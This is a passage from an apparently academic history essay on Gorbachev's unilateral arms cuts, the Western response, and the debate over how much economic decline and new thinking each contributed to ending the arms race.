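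But a less risky cut is weaker evidence of peaceful intentions, because a hostile state can also make it more easily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American officials see a 40 per cent chance that the Soviet leaders are peaceful, and need to be two-thirds sure before they will reciprocate. They think peaceful leaders would make a certain deep cut nine times in ten, and hostile ones only twice in ten. If they see the cut, their estimate should rise to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent, which is enough. Now suppose peaceful leaders would make a smaller cut still nine times in ten, but hostile ones would make it seven times in ten. Seeing that cut should raise the estimate only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.42), or 46 per cent, and the officials should go on arming.

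Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can always find a step of the right size, however little they trust each other at first. The step must be large enough that a hostile state would rather exploit the other side than take it, yet small enough that a peaceful state will risk it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. Players chose twice whether to cooperate, with less at stake in the first round, and did not know whether their partner had peaceful or hostile payoffs. First steps of middling importance built the most trust, as Kydd predicted. But even peaceful pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and low initial trust held them back. If governments behave like these players, a rival may need far more reassurance than the theory suggests.

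### The speech at the United Nations

In the summer of 1988 Soviet officials were considering a cut of 500,000 men as part of mutual reductions in Europe, and this became Gorbachev's largest unilateral step. In June Georgy Arbatov, director of the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, cautiously suggested to Gorbachev that it might be time to cut some forces, perhaps tanks, without waiting. According to *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008), once it was clear that START would not be ready before Reagan left office, Gorbachev wanted something that would keep up momentum with the next president. In late October he decided to make the cuts alone and announce them at the United Nations. He told his advisers that the speech should be "Fulton in reverse", the opposite of Winston Churchill's 1946 "Iron Curtain" speech at Fulton, Missouri.

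Gorbachev raised the plan with the Politburo on 3 November, after the scheduled business. Chernyaev (1988) noted in his diary that he was "clearly nervous". Gorbachev began by saying that young Communists had asked him why the country needed such a big army. He said that the army took the best scientists and equipment, and that perestroika, his programme of economic and political reform, could not succeed if the army stayed as it was. Ryzhkov, the prime minister, added tensely that without cuts the next five-year plan would fail and living standards would not improve.

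Gorbachev also had military and diplomatic reasons. He asked how anyone could believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive while strong tank forces, with bridging units for crossing rivers, stood in East Germany. He thought that if the situation in Hungary grew worse, Soviet troops would be driven out rather than leave voluntarily. He expected the cuts, following the INF Treaty and the decision to leave Afghanistan, to convince the world that Soviet policy was more than "empty talk". He said only at the end that he meant unilateral cuts, separate from the proposals for the coming negotiations. The notes record no objection, but Gorbachev gave no figures.

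On 7 December he told the General Assembly that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 men within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband, and the forces in those countries would lose 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks in all. Some of the units best suited to attack, such as those for landing troops or forcing river crossings, would also leave. In total, Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. (Savranskaya and Blanton list all of these weapons as leaving Eastern Europe, which doubles the number of tanks withdrawn from there.) Gorbachev also promised cuts in Asia, including the withdrawal of much of the Soviet force in Mongolia.

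The cut was modest in numbers. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet strength at 5,096,000, so the cut would remove about a tenth and leave the Soviet Union with more than twice as many military personnel as the United States. It also raised the question of whether the men would come from combat units or construction brigades. The Politburo had anticipated this question. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), the leaders actually planned to remove 600,000 men, including 100,000 construction troops. Shevardnadze wanted to announce the larger figure, but Gorbachev refused because he expected critics to use the construction troops to belittle the rest of the cut.

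The choice of units was stronger evidence of Soviet intentions than the total size of the cuts. A government planning to attack Western Europe might well have reduced second-rate divisions deep inside the Soviet Union, but it would not have started with tank divisions in East Germany. However, nothing obliged Gorbachev to complete the withdrawals, and a large Soviet force would remain in Eastern Europe afterwards.

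When the Politburo met again on 27 and 28 December, Gorbachev said the speech had silenced people who claimed that new thinking, his doctrine of mutual security, was only words and that Moscow had not withdrawn "a single tank". He worried that the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, whom he considered very cautious, would take a long pause and slow his diplomacy. He also told his colleagues that they must keep military spending secret a little longer. If they admitted that they could not plan the economy without the cuts, he said, they would have to explain why, and the world would answer that they should cut spending by three quarters.

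The secrecy had a strategic use, though Gorbachev may not have thought of it that way. Some Americans were already arguing that Moscow was making concessions because it had no choice, and Gorbachev told the Politburo that this view would "devalue" his proposals. Cuts made to avoid bankruptcy would not prove peaceful intent, because a hostile government might have had to make them too. But secrecy also made the cuts harder to verify. Shevardnadze complained at the meeting that the Ministry of Defence wanted only "permissible" openness, and only about troops leaving allied countries. He feared that opponents would question whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. Yazov, the defence minister, replied that the ministry would reveal what it could, and proposed to withdraw three divisions in 1989 and three in 1990.

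### Washington's slow answer

The speech took American intelligence by surprise. In an estimate issued two weeks earlier, it had judged that Moscow preferred to trade reductions with NATO and that any one-sided step would probably be a disguised reorganisation. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators behind closed doors while Gorbachev spoke, and had just dismissed reports of very large cuts as unfounded when news of the 500,000-troop cut arrived. He admitted that if his office had predicted such a figure a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy". It had struggled to get a hearing even for a possible cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

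The public reaction was much warmer than the official one. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and former NATO commander Andrew Goodpaster called the cuts the most significant step since NATO's founding. Reagan told Gorbachev at lunch that day, on Governors Island in New York harbour, that it all sounded good to him, while Bush said he would need a little time.

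Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev had created a mood of optimism with "a largely rhetorical flourish" and opposed an early summit because he feared it would make the West complacent. In March 1989 he sent Bush a memorandum on "Getting Ahead of Gorbachev" that described the troop cuts only as "reported", according to the National Security Archive (2017). His priority in Europe was to replace NATO's ageing short-range Lance nuclear missiles. Before the Malta summit that December, Bush's advisers were still trying to keep arms control off the agenda.

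Some of this caution was reasonable. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* shows that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's even after the promised cuts. Some officials also suspected Gorbachev of trying to separate West Germany from its allies. Two days after the speech, the Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed out that it would affect Western budgets at once, while the Soviet cuts would come later. Allied governments shared this worry. According to the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials told Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, that they would find it hard to maintain military spending if the public felt less threatened. Their reaction makes sense politically, but it suggests that some governments feared Gorbachev's announcement because their voters believed it.

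American analysts also disagreed about what the cuts meant. In an intelligence estimate of April 1989, some saw Gorbachev's policy as a tactic to gain "breathing space" before the competition resumed, while others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests. Savranskaya and Blanton blame the first group for a lost year in which the two countries could have agreed on deep cuts in strategic and short-range nuclear weapons. They show convincingly that Gorbachev was ready to move faster than Bush. But even a willing president might not have settled START's technical disputes, especially over sea-launched cruise missiles, in a few months.

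The NATO allies changed American policy before Gorbachev did so directly. Chancellor Helmut Kohl did not want new nuclear missiles on West German soil and pressed for talks with Moscow instead. At a summit in late May 1989, the allies postponed the decision on replacing the Lance missile, and Bush abandoned the replacement a year later. At the same summit, Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each limit their troops in Europe to 275,000. The United States would have withdrawn about 30,000 troops and the Soviet Union about 325,000, many more than Gorbachev had volunteered to withdraw.

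The Soviet cuts became part of the negotiations in Vienna that led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in November 1990. The treaty set the same ceilings for each alliance, including 20,000 tanks, and so required far deeper cuts in the East. NATO had long wanted this, and the day after the UN speech it said it would seek bigger reductions in negotiations, according to The Press' *Soviets to cut Armed Forces by 500,000 men* (1988). Early the next year, Thomson told the Senate in *Implications of the Gorbachev Force Cuts* (1989) that an agreement on NATO's terms now seemed possible. Gorbachev had made an agreement easier by accepting, before the talks began, that the side with more weapons should give up more.

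### The military budget of 1989

On 18 January 1989 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut military spending by 14.2 per cent and the production of weapons and equipment by 19.5 per cent. Foreigners could not tell how much money the spending cut represented, because no serious Western analyst believed the official defence budget of about 20 billion roubles. In May Gorbachev gave a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times as much.

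The cut in production was easier for outsiders to check, because satellites and other intelligence sources could track what left the factories. Bidgood and Revill report that the Pentagon confirmed the cut in 1991. The largest reductions were in weapons for land war, where output had fallen by nearly 30 per cent. No Western government answered with a matching cut. American military spending, adjusted for inflation, had already been falling since the mid-1980s, mostly because Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. Gorbachev's announcement gave those who wanted further cuts another argument.

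### The paired initiatives of 1991

In the autumn of 1991 the United States was the first to announce cuts. In August Soviet officials had held Gorbachev prisoner in Crimea for three days and tried to seize power. Bush's advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, especially the thousands of small weapons spread among army units and ships. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw and destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow did, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

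| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all that are launched from the ground | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy some |
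| Bombers | Take off alert; cancel a new short-range missile | Take off alert; cancel a new short-range missile |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due to go under START off alert; cancel mobile missile programmes | Take 503 off alert; cancel a small mobile missile; keep rail-based missiles at their bases |
| Further steps | One command for all strategic forces | One command for all strategic forces; fewer warheads than START allows; no nuclear tests for a year |

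Bush handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had handled the test moratorium. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. The two had also known each other for six years. Some senior Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine, but the expected savings helped to persuade them. Kataev, the defence-industry official whose papers Podvig used, estimated that the Soviet measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Gorbachev's advisers considered abolishing the bomber force, but Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the new defence minister and a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

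Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, exchanged another round of cuts in January 1992. Susan Koch, an American official who worked on the initiatives, writes that the American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history. Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend the initiatives as a model for when formal talks are stuck. Their weakness is that they included no inspections, and Koch says it remains uncertain how many of its promised cuts Russia carried out. No treaty has ever limited tactical nuclear weapons.

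Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in 1985, and Washington refused to follow. When he stopped again in 1991, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests, and Bush signed it in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to the halt ever since. The two Soviet steps were nearly the same, so the difference in the American response must have come from the circumstances. By 1991 the United States had finished most of its nuclear modernisation and had less need to test, and it no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy. Bidgood and Revill draw the same lesson from their three cases, that one-sided steps work better when both sides have stopped modernising and some trust already exists, but they offer it as a hypothesis because they have so few cases.

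### Did talks or one-sided acts do the work?

In RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* (1991), Richard Bitzinger considered Gorbachev's policy in light of Osgood's scheme. Arms control had clearly succeeded, and he asked whether it had done so because of the one-sided steps or in spite of them. The dates help to answer that question.

| Soviet step | First change in Western policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite moratorium, August 1983 | Congress bans American tests against objects in space | 28 months |
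| First nuclear test moratorium, August 1985 | Expert talks on testing, but no halt | 11 months |
| Troop cuts, December 1988 | Bush proposes troop limits in Europe | Under 6 months |
| Budget cut, January 1989 | None that can be traced to it | None |
| Second nuclear test moratorium, October 1991 | Congress halts American tests | 12 months |

Osgood's scheme fits the record only loosely. He expected a rival government to answer small steps with small steps of its own, and Reagan's never did. The closest replies were the two test bans passed by Congress, which went further than the White House wanted. Gorbachev's most effective step was also not small, and he took larger steps without waiting for the earlier ones to be rewarded. Osgood was right, however, that persistence matters. By December 1988 Gorbachev had kept to the test moratorium, signed the INF Treaty and begun to leave Afghanistan,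 so observers had better reason to believe the speech.

Kydd's theory explains more. It accounts for the failure of the first test moratorium, which a hostile government could easily have imitated, and for the much stronger effect of withdrawing tank divisions. It is less able to explain why Scowcroft and the other sceptics, who saw the same signal as everybody else, barely changed their view for months. Yoder and Haynes found similar stubbornness in laboratory experiments. The sceptics might also answer that Gorbachev's cuts did not yet prove much, since the Soviet Union kept its numerical advantage and could have stopped halfway.

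Most weapons reductions still came through negotiation. The INF Treaty, the conventional forces treaty and START all came from talks, and only treaties brought inspections and limits that a later government could not quietly drop. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the START talks to gain an advantage, and that the final treaty reflected Washington's idea of a stable nuclear balance rather than a compromise with Moscow's. If so, Gorbachev may have lost more through negotiated concessions than through unilateral cuts.

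The one-sided steps produced cuts that the talks had not. For fifteen years, from 1973, the two alliances had negotiated over troops in Central Europe without agreeing even on how many Soviet soldiers were there. Gorbachev then conceded in one speech that his side should make the larger cuts. The initiatives of 1991 removed thousands of weapons that negotiators had hardly discussed, but they came after four years of treaties and summits, when Washington was worried about Soviet collapse rather than Soviet attack. Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, argues that neither the decline of Soviet power nor domestic politics alone explains the 1991 cuts, and stresses the role of leaders.

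The threshold formula also allows a less flattering account of Gorbachev's cuts. It assumes that *P* is larger than *S*, meaning that a state is worse off if it holds back while its rival arms. A ruinous enough arms race can reverse that order. If *S* is 2.2 and *P* is 2, the threshold falls below zero, and a government should cut its forces even if it is certain that its rival will not. In his November 1988 warning, Ryzhkov came close to saying that the Soviet Union had reached this point. If it had, Gorbachev could have begun the cuts without trusting the West, and the sceptics in Washington would have been right that the cuts showed need as well as goodwill. But need does not explain why he started with the tank divisions in East Germany, since disbanding units at home would also have saved money.

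## How much did economic crisis contribute?

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was probably spending about 15 per cent of its output on defence, more than twice the American share, and its growth had been slowing for 25 years. This strain gave Gorbachev a strong reason to leave the arms race, and it largely explains why he began cutting his own forces at the end of 1988. It explains much less about the missile concessions of 1986 and 1987, and very little of the strain came from SDI.

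### The size of the burden

In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles. The previous official figure, about 20 billion, had covered only the upkeep of the troops, military construction and pensions, because officials had put weapons and military research under civilian headings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* (1989), Akhromeyev told journalists that the new figure was complete, and that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending".

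Most Western estimates of the defence burden, meaning military spending as a share of national output, were higher.

| Estimate | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Official Soviet budget before May 1989 | 2 to 3 per cent |
| Gorbachev's figure, May 1989 | 8.4 per cent |
| Western contributors to a Swedish study, 1987 | 10 to 15 per cent |
| CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency, 1989 | 15 to 17 per cent |
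| Committee on the Present Danger, 1989 | 23 to 25 per cent |
| United States, 1986 and 1989 | 6.7 and 5.9 per cent |

The Soviet share of 8.4 per cent and the American share of 5.9 per cent come from documents described in a Hoover Institution article on the decision to publish the budget. The Swedish figures are in Papers Past's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* gives the estimates of the American agencies and of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish lobby group that counted more items as military.

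The CIA had good reason to doubt low estimates of the Soviet military burden. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military programmes were at least as large, so its burden should have been about twice as heavy, yet some calculations made the two nearly equal. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* called this the GNP paradox. By the early 1980s the CIA put military spending at about 14 per cent of GNP in the Soviet Union and 7 per cent in the United States.

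### Heavy and light roubles

The estimates depend on prices as well as on what they include. The CIA counted Soviet tanks, ships and soldiers, multiplied each by a price and added up the results. *Many Burdens of Defense*, an older CIA essay, puts the defence effort at about 8 per cent of Soviet output in rouble prices and 11 per cent in dollar prices. The currency matters partly because a Soviet conscript earned 7 roubles a month, so the army looked cheap in roubles but expensive at American wages.

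Rouble prices also understated the cost of weapons, because the state subsidised them. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (2003) uses 1988 figures that the economist Dmitri Steinberg collected in Moscow. The Ministry of Defence paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons and equipment. The arms factories received another 20.4 billion in direct subsidies and took 3.8 billion from their civilian business, and their suppliers provided a further 20.5 billion in subsidies. The real cost was therefore 78.9 billion, or 2.3 times what the ministry paid. Economists called the ministry's money "heavy roubles" because each one bought so much.

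Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tank costs 230,000 roubles in steel, labour and electricity to build. The army buys it for 100,000 roubles, and the state covers the other 130,000 from the budget for civilian industry. The military budget then shows 100,000 roubles, although the country has given up 230,000 roubles' worth of other goods.

The same correction raises the national burden from 8.4 to about 13 per cent of output. Adding the 44.7 billion roubles of subsidies in 1988 to Gorbachev's 77.3 billion for 1989 gives 122 billion, and Soviet output in 1989 was about 924 billion. The share is slightly lower if we also raise output to include the subsidies. This closes well over half the gap with the CIA's lower figure. CIA analysts later thought that the true cost in 1989 might be 130 to 160 billion roubles.

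Much higher estimates are less reliable. Harrison examined what appears to be a secret Soviet report from January 1981, which put defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles, more than a fifth of output. He could not confirm that it was genuine, and some of its totals are suspiciously neat, such as exactly 40 per cent of five years' spending for maintaining the armed forces and exactly 25 per cent for weapons.

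*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) puts Soviet military spending at 15 to 20 per cent of economic output in the early 1980s. It describes this as at least four times the American level, but the American share was about 6 per cent, which makes the ratio closer to three.

### What the leaders thought they were spending

Gorbachev's figure for military spending was shaped partly by diplomacy. In November 1986 the Central Committee resolved to be more open about military affairs. The following April Oleg Beliakov, the party official responsible for the defence industry, suggested an "artificial formulation of a figure" that would include the published 20 billion roubles and give a share of output "not worse" than that of the developed capitalist countries. In August 1987 the leadership put off publication for two or three years. Harrison, in *Secrets,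 Lies, and Half Truths*, judges that the figures eventually published were probably better than a half-truth.

Akhromeyev had resisted publishing the true figure for military spending because he thought it would look too small to be believed. He also thought foreign and domestic myths about huge spending were useful because they excused the low Soviet standard of living. The Hoover Institution article argues that none of the officials in this dispute saw the country as crushed by its defence spending, which counts against the view that the arms race was bankrupting it.

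The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Akhromeyev was speaking for the armed forces and the prices he saw were subsidised. When Gorbachev and Ryzhkov proposed the troop cuts to the Politburo in November 1988, they said economic reform would fail without them. But the dispute shows that even senior officials had no reliable measure of the burden, so they cannot have made their decisions by comparing exact costs.

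### A slowing economy

Soviet economic growth had been slowing since about 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy in the decade before Gorbachev took office, based on CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. Soviet output had never exceeded 57 per cent of American output, and the gap was now widening.

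Slow growth hurt the Soviet Union more than it would have hurt a market economy, because many Soviet goods were badly made and factories had to keep replacing them. The country was also falling behind in electronics. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with almost 8.7 million in the United States. Vadim Medvedev, a member of Gorbachev's Politburo, recalled that the leaders assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen.

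World oil prices fell by more than half between late 1985 and the summer of 1986, and oil was the main source of the Western currency the Soviet Union used to buy grain and machinery. The effect took some time to appear in the Soviet balance of payments in convertible currencies, which had a surplus of $0.6 billion in 1986 but deficits of $2.3 billion in 1987 and $3.7 billion in 1989.

Gorbachev later put the cost of dealing with the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, at 18 billion roubles. Ryzhkov told the legislature in 1989 that the war in Afghanistan had cost about 5 billion roubles a year. That was roughly a fifteenth of the announced defence budget. Moscow was also subsidising its Eastern European allies by sending them oil and raw materials in exchange for goods that would have been hard to sell elsewhere.

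None of these costs was large enough to ruin an economy with an annual output of more than 900 billion roubles, but they came while Gorbachev's own policies were weakening the state's finances. His anti-alcohol campaign, for example, reduced revenue from vodka. Brooks and Wohlforth give the following figures, which mix CIA estimates with Soviet data.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
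|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output, per cent | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
| Budget deficit, per cent of output | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Economic growth in 1986 came from a good harvest. The deficit more than tripled between 1986 and 1988, the year Gorbachev decided on unilateral cuts.

### The plan that raised military spending

Gorbachev first responded to decline by spending more on defence. His predecessors had held down the growth of the military budget, but he wrote an increase into the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. He also tried to end the Afghan war by escalating it and agreed to send more arms to allies in the Third World. Brooks and Wohlforth think he expected to pay for all this with faster growth, led by the arms industry, the most capable part of the economy.

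On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would be drawn into another round of the arms race, and that "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He feared that Japan and West Germany might add their strength to that of the United States, and said that the pressure on the Soviet economy would be "unbelievable".

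Brooks and Wohlforth say Gorbachev gave the warning at a Politburo session, while Savranskaya and Blanton list the document as instructions to the group preparing for the summit. Which description is right affects how reliable the warning is as evidence. Gorbachev was trying to persuade sceptical officials to accept concessions, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound as bad as possible. One of those officials, the KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov, objected even to the word "concessions". Still, the warning fits what Gorbachev said on other occasions, and it was about a future arms race, so he could give it while his own plan was raising military spending.

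By 1988 the attempt to speed up growth had clearly failed. Gorbachev decided on the troop cuts that autumn and announced the budget cut in January 1989. Harrison quotes two former Soviet officials, one of them a former head of the Military-Industrial Commission, who date the peak of real defence spending to 1988–89. The plan for 1990 set defence spending at 71 billion roubles, 8 per cent less than in 1989. The first real reductions therefore came about four years after Gorbachev took office, and two to three years after his most far-reaching proposals on nuclear weapons.

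### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

According to a popular account, summarised by Pacific Forum, the United States deliberately drew the Soviet Union into a military competition it could not afford, and Reagan's missile defence programme finally made the burden too great. This account can be true only if the Soviet Union spent heavily on its response to SDI and that spending caused or greatly worsened the economic crisis.

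Podvig thinks it unlikely that the Soviet response to SDI put any measurable stress on the economy. The most expensive projects were already under way before Reagan's speech, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. Podvig gives no total in roubles, but a programme large enough to bankrupt a superpower would have produced many factories, launches and weapons, and this one produced few.

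The timing does not fit an economic explanation either. In the records Podvig used, officials at the Central Committee's defence-industry department began to discuss the efficiency of military spending regularly in the second half of 1987, and the subject became prominent only in 1988. By then the leadership had already turned from matching SDI to cheaper countermeasures.

The wider claim that military spending as a whole bankrupted the country is harder to dismiss, because the burden was certainly heavy. But it had been heavy for a long time. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts Soviet military spending at an almost constant 11 to 13 per cent of GNP from 1967 to 1977. Brooks and Wohlforth find that the share rose in the early and mid-1980s, but the estimates show no sudden surge to match Reagan's buildup. American military spending was already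 falling by the time Soviet spending peaked.

Harrison also objects on theoretical grounds that a country moving resources from consumption to defence lowers its standard of living permanently but can keep growing at the same rate. If it takes the resources from investment, growth slows for a time and then recovers, because each additional machine adds more output when there are fewer of them. This may not fully apply to the Soviet Union, where factories found it hard to replace workers with machines, so a constant defence share could do more harm each year. Even so, output collapsed in 1990 and 1991, after Gorbachev had begun to cut military spending. If the arms race had been the main cause of the collapse, the cuts should have brought some relief.

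There is better support for the weaker claim that Gorbachev feared the cost of a future arms race, and the October 1986 warning is good evidence for it. But SDI may not have been the main reason for that fear. Soviet generals had worried since the early 1980s about American conventional weapons that used advanced electronics, and the Soviet Union had no cheap answer to those. It did have a cheap answer to SDI, and ten days after the warning the Politburo asked for countermeasures. Soviet planners expected attacking SDI's satellites to cost less than 1 per cent as much as the two programmes to match SDI.

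### Did decline make retreat likely?

Brooks and Wohlforth make a more careful economic argument, in which SDI has no special role. They think the Soviet Union was unusually sensitive to decline because it had one obvious rival to measure itself against and had never come close to that rival's economic strength. When Britain declined before 1914, it could hope that its competitors would check one another, but Moscow's strongest competitors were all allied with the United States. A heavy defence burden and a growing technological lag made matters worse.

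They also explain why Gorbachev opened the country to the West as well as reducing its commitments. In the 1980s Western companies increasingly developed technology through alliances with one another and spread production across several countries. New agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from about 27 a year in the late 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. The Soviet bloc had almost no part in this. Withdrawing behind its borders and concentrating resources on a few military technologies, as it had in the 1950s, would have cost far more than before.

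Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence concerns conservatives in the leadership. If new ideas had driven the retreat, people who disliked those ideas should have opposed it. Yet Ligachev and Ryzhkov, whose economic programme was more conservative than Gorbachev's, wanted to reduce the cost of the Soviet Union's international position even more than he did. Senior officers later said in interviews and memoirs that the economy could not bear the military burden. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new ideas were largely a product of decline. English objects in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that they neglect the influence of the reformers who developed those ideas.

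The agreement they describe is convincing up to a point, though memoirs written after the Soviet collapse tend to make the retreat look unavoidable. The agreement also covered only a broad aim. A general could favour a cheaper army and still oppose particular concessions, as Sokolov did when he called giving up the Oka missile a state crime.

The long delay is a bigger problem for the economic explanation. Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 contain many worried remarks about Soviet decline. Brezhnev lectured his commanders on keeping down defence costs in 1982, and he and his colleagues ruled out invading Poland partly because they could not afford it. But they did not cut the armed forces or offer lopsided arms agreements. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) argued that the military budget had kept growing for two decades while the economy slowed mainly because of the leaders'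 priorities and the institutions that protected those priorities. He was sceptical that foreign threats explained the growth.

Brooks and Wohlforth reply that leaders need years to recognise a trend and usually try milder remedies first. That is reasonable, but they admit that scholars have not settled how long a delay would count against their theory. Without such a limit, almost any date for the retreat would fit the theory.

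The order of events after 1985 also counts against them. They write that Gorbachev's foreign policy became truly radical only after his economic programme had failed, in about 1988. By then he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, offered to halve strategic arms, accepted intrusive inspections and signed the INF Treaty, while military spending was rising. In the notes of the February 1987 meeting that untied the package, nobody mentions the cost of the missiles. Their theory fits the troop and budget cuts of 1988 and 1989 much better, since these came just after the deficit had risen sharply and Ryzhkov defended them on economic grounds.

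Economic decline also left Soviet leaders with more than one option. In the early 1980s senior officers proposed a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the earlier nuclear effort. Gorbachev could have tried this, or frozen the budget and waited for Washington to offer better terms. North Korea, which was far poorer, went on developing nuclear weapons through a famine in the 1990s. It was not trying to equal a superpower in every kind of weapon, but its example shows that even a very poor state can keep arming if its rulers are willing to let the population suffer.

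A simple model that Harrison discusses shows where Soviet leaders had a choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and needs 83 to feed its people and maintain its machines, leaving 17 for defence. If its leaders believe they must spend half as much as their rival, and the rival spends 32, they need 16 and can just afford it. If the rival raises its spending to 40, they need 20, which brings the total to 103, more than the economy produces.

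The leaders must then let living standards fall, neglect their factories or decide that they can be safe with less than half of the rival's spending. Harrison warns that real limits are seldom this sharp. Germany tripled its arms production between 1941 and 1944 while Allied aircraft bombed its cities. Gorbachev chose to lower the estimate of what Soviet security required, and nuclear weapons gave him more room to do so than a leader without them would have had. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that the margin of safety these weapons provided made the retreat easier for many Soviet officials to accept.

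## How much did new thinking and a change of leaders contribute?

Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to spend less on arms, but Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko faced much the same decline and continued the arms race. Gorbachev had different ideas about what his country needed to be safe, which he called new thinking, and he promoted people who shared them. These ideas and people did most to shape the missile concessions of 1986 and 1987, which came before the economic crisis became acute. By the time of the troop cuts of 1988, many officials who disliked new thinking also wanted to save money, so it is harder to say what another leader would have done.

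### What Gorbachev meant by new thinking

New thinking combined four claims. The first was that nobody could win a nuclear war, so nuclear weapons beyond those needed to deter one had no political use. Reagan accepted that premise at Geneva in November 1985, when he and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Second, security had to be mutual, because a country that frightens its rival gives it a reason to arm. Third, interests that all people share, above all survival, came before class interests. Fourth, under reasonable sufficiency, armed forces needed only to be large enough to deter or repel an attack, even if the rival had more of some weapon.

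Reasonable sufficiency had the most direct consequences for the arms race. Suppose each superpower has 100 missiles of some type, and the Soviet Union needs 60 to deter an attack. If the United States builds 50 more, a Soviet government committed to parity must build 50 too. A government that follows reasonable sufficiency builds more only if the new American missiles could destroy enough of its own to leave fewer than 60. The doctrine does not specify who decides how many missiles are enough, and Soviet civilians and officers soon disagreed about that.

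Gorbachev set out much of the new thinking at the 27th Party Congress, which opened in February 1986. He said that no country could now protect itself by military technology alone and that security was a political task. The congress also approved a new party programme. In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev explained that the programme no longer described peaceful coexistence with the West as a "specific form of class struggle". Under the old formula, Moscow could sign treaties with capitalist states only as another way of carrying on the contest with them.

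Four years into Gorbachev's rule, Van Oudenaren's *The Tradition of Change in Soviet Foreign Policy* summarised new thinking as a smaller role for class struggle and more emphasis on mutual security and political settlements. Many people outside the Soviet Union already believed that security had to be mutual in the nuclear age. According to a Hoover Institution text, Gorbachev's real innovation was to abandon Lenin's analysis of imperialism, which placed the struggle between capital and labour at the centre of international relations. As long as Soviet leaders believed that capitalist states were bound to be hostile, they could not expect concessions to make their country safer.

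Gorbachev took new thinking furthest at the United Nations in December 1988. In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988), he praised the French and Russian revolutions for changing the course of history, then said that "there emerges before us today a different world" that needed a different approach. He based Soviet policy on the common interests of mankind and said that every nation, without exception, must be free to choose its own system. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the speech "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle", according to Savranskaya and Blanton.

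### Where the ideas came from

Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, led an international commission whose 1982 report, *Common Security*, argued that neither superpower could make itself safe at the other's expense. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat. The Soviet member was Arbatov, the leadership's adviser on the United States. People close to the Kremlin therefore knew the argument well three years before Gorbachev took office.

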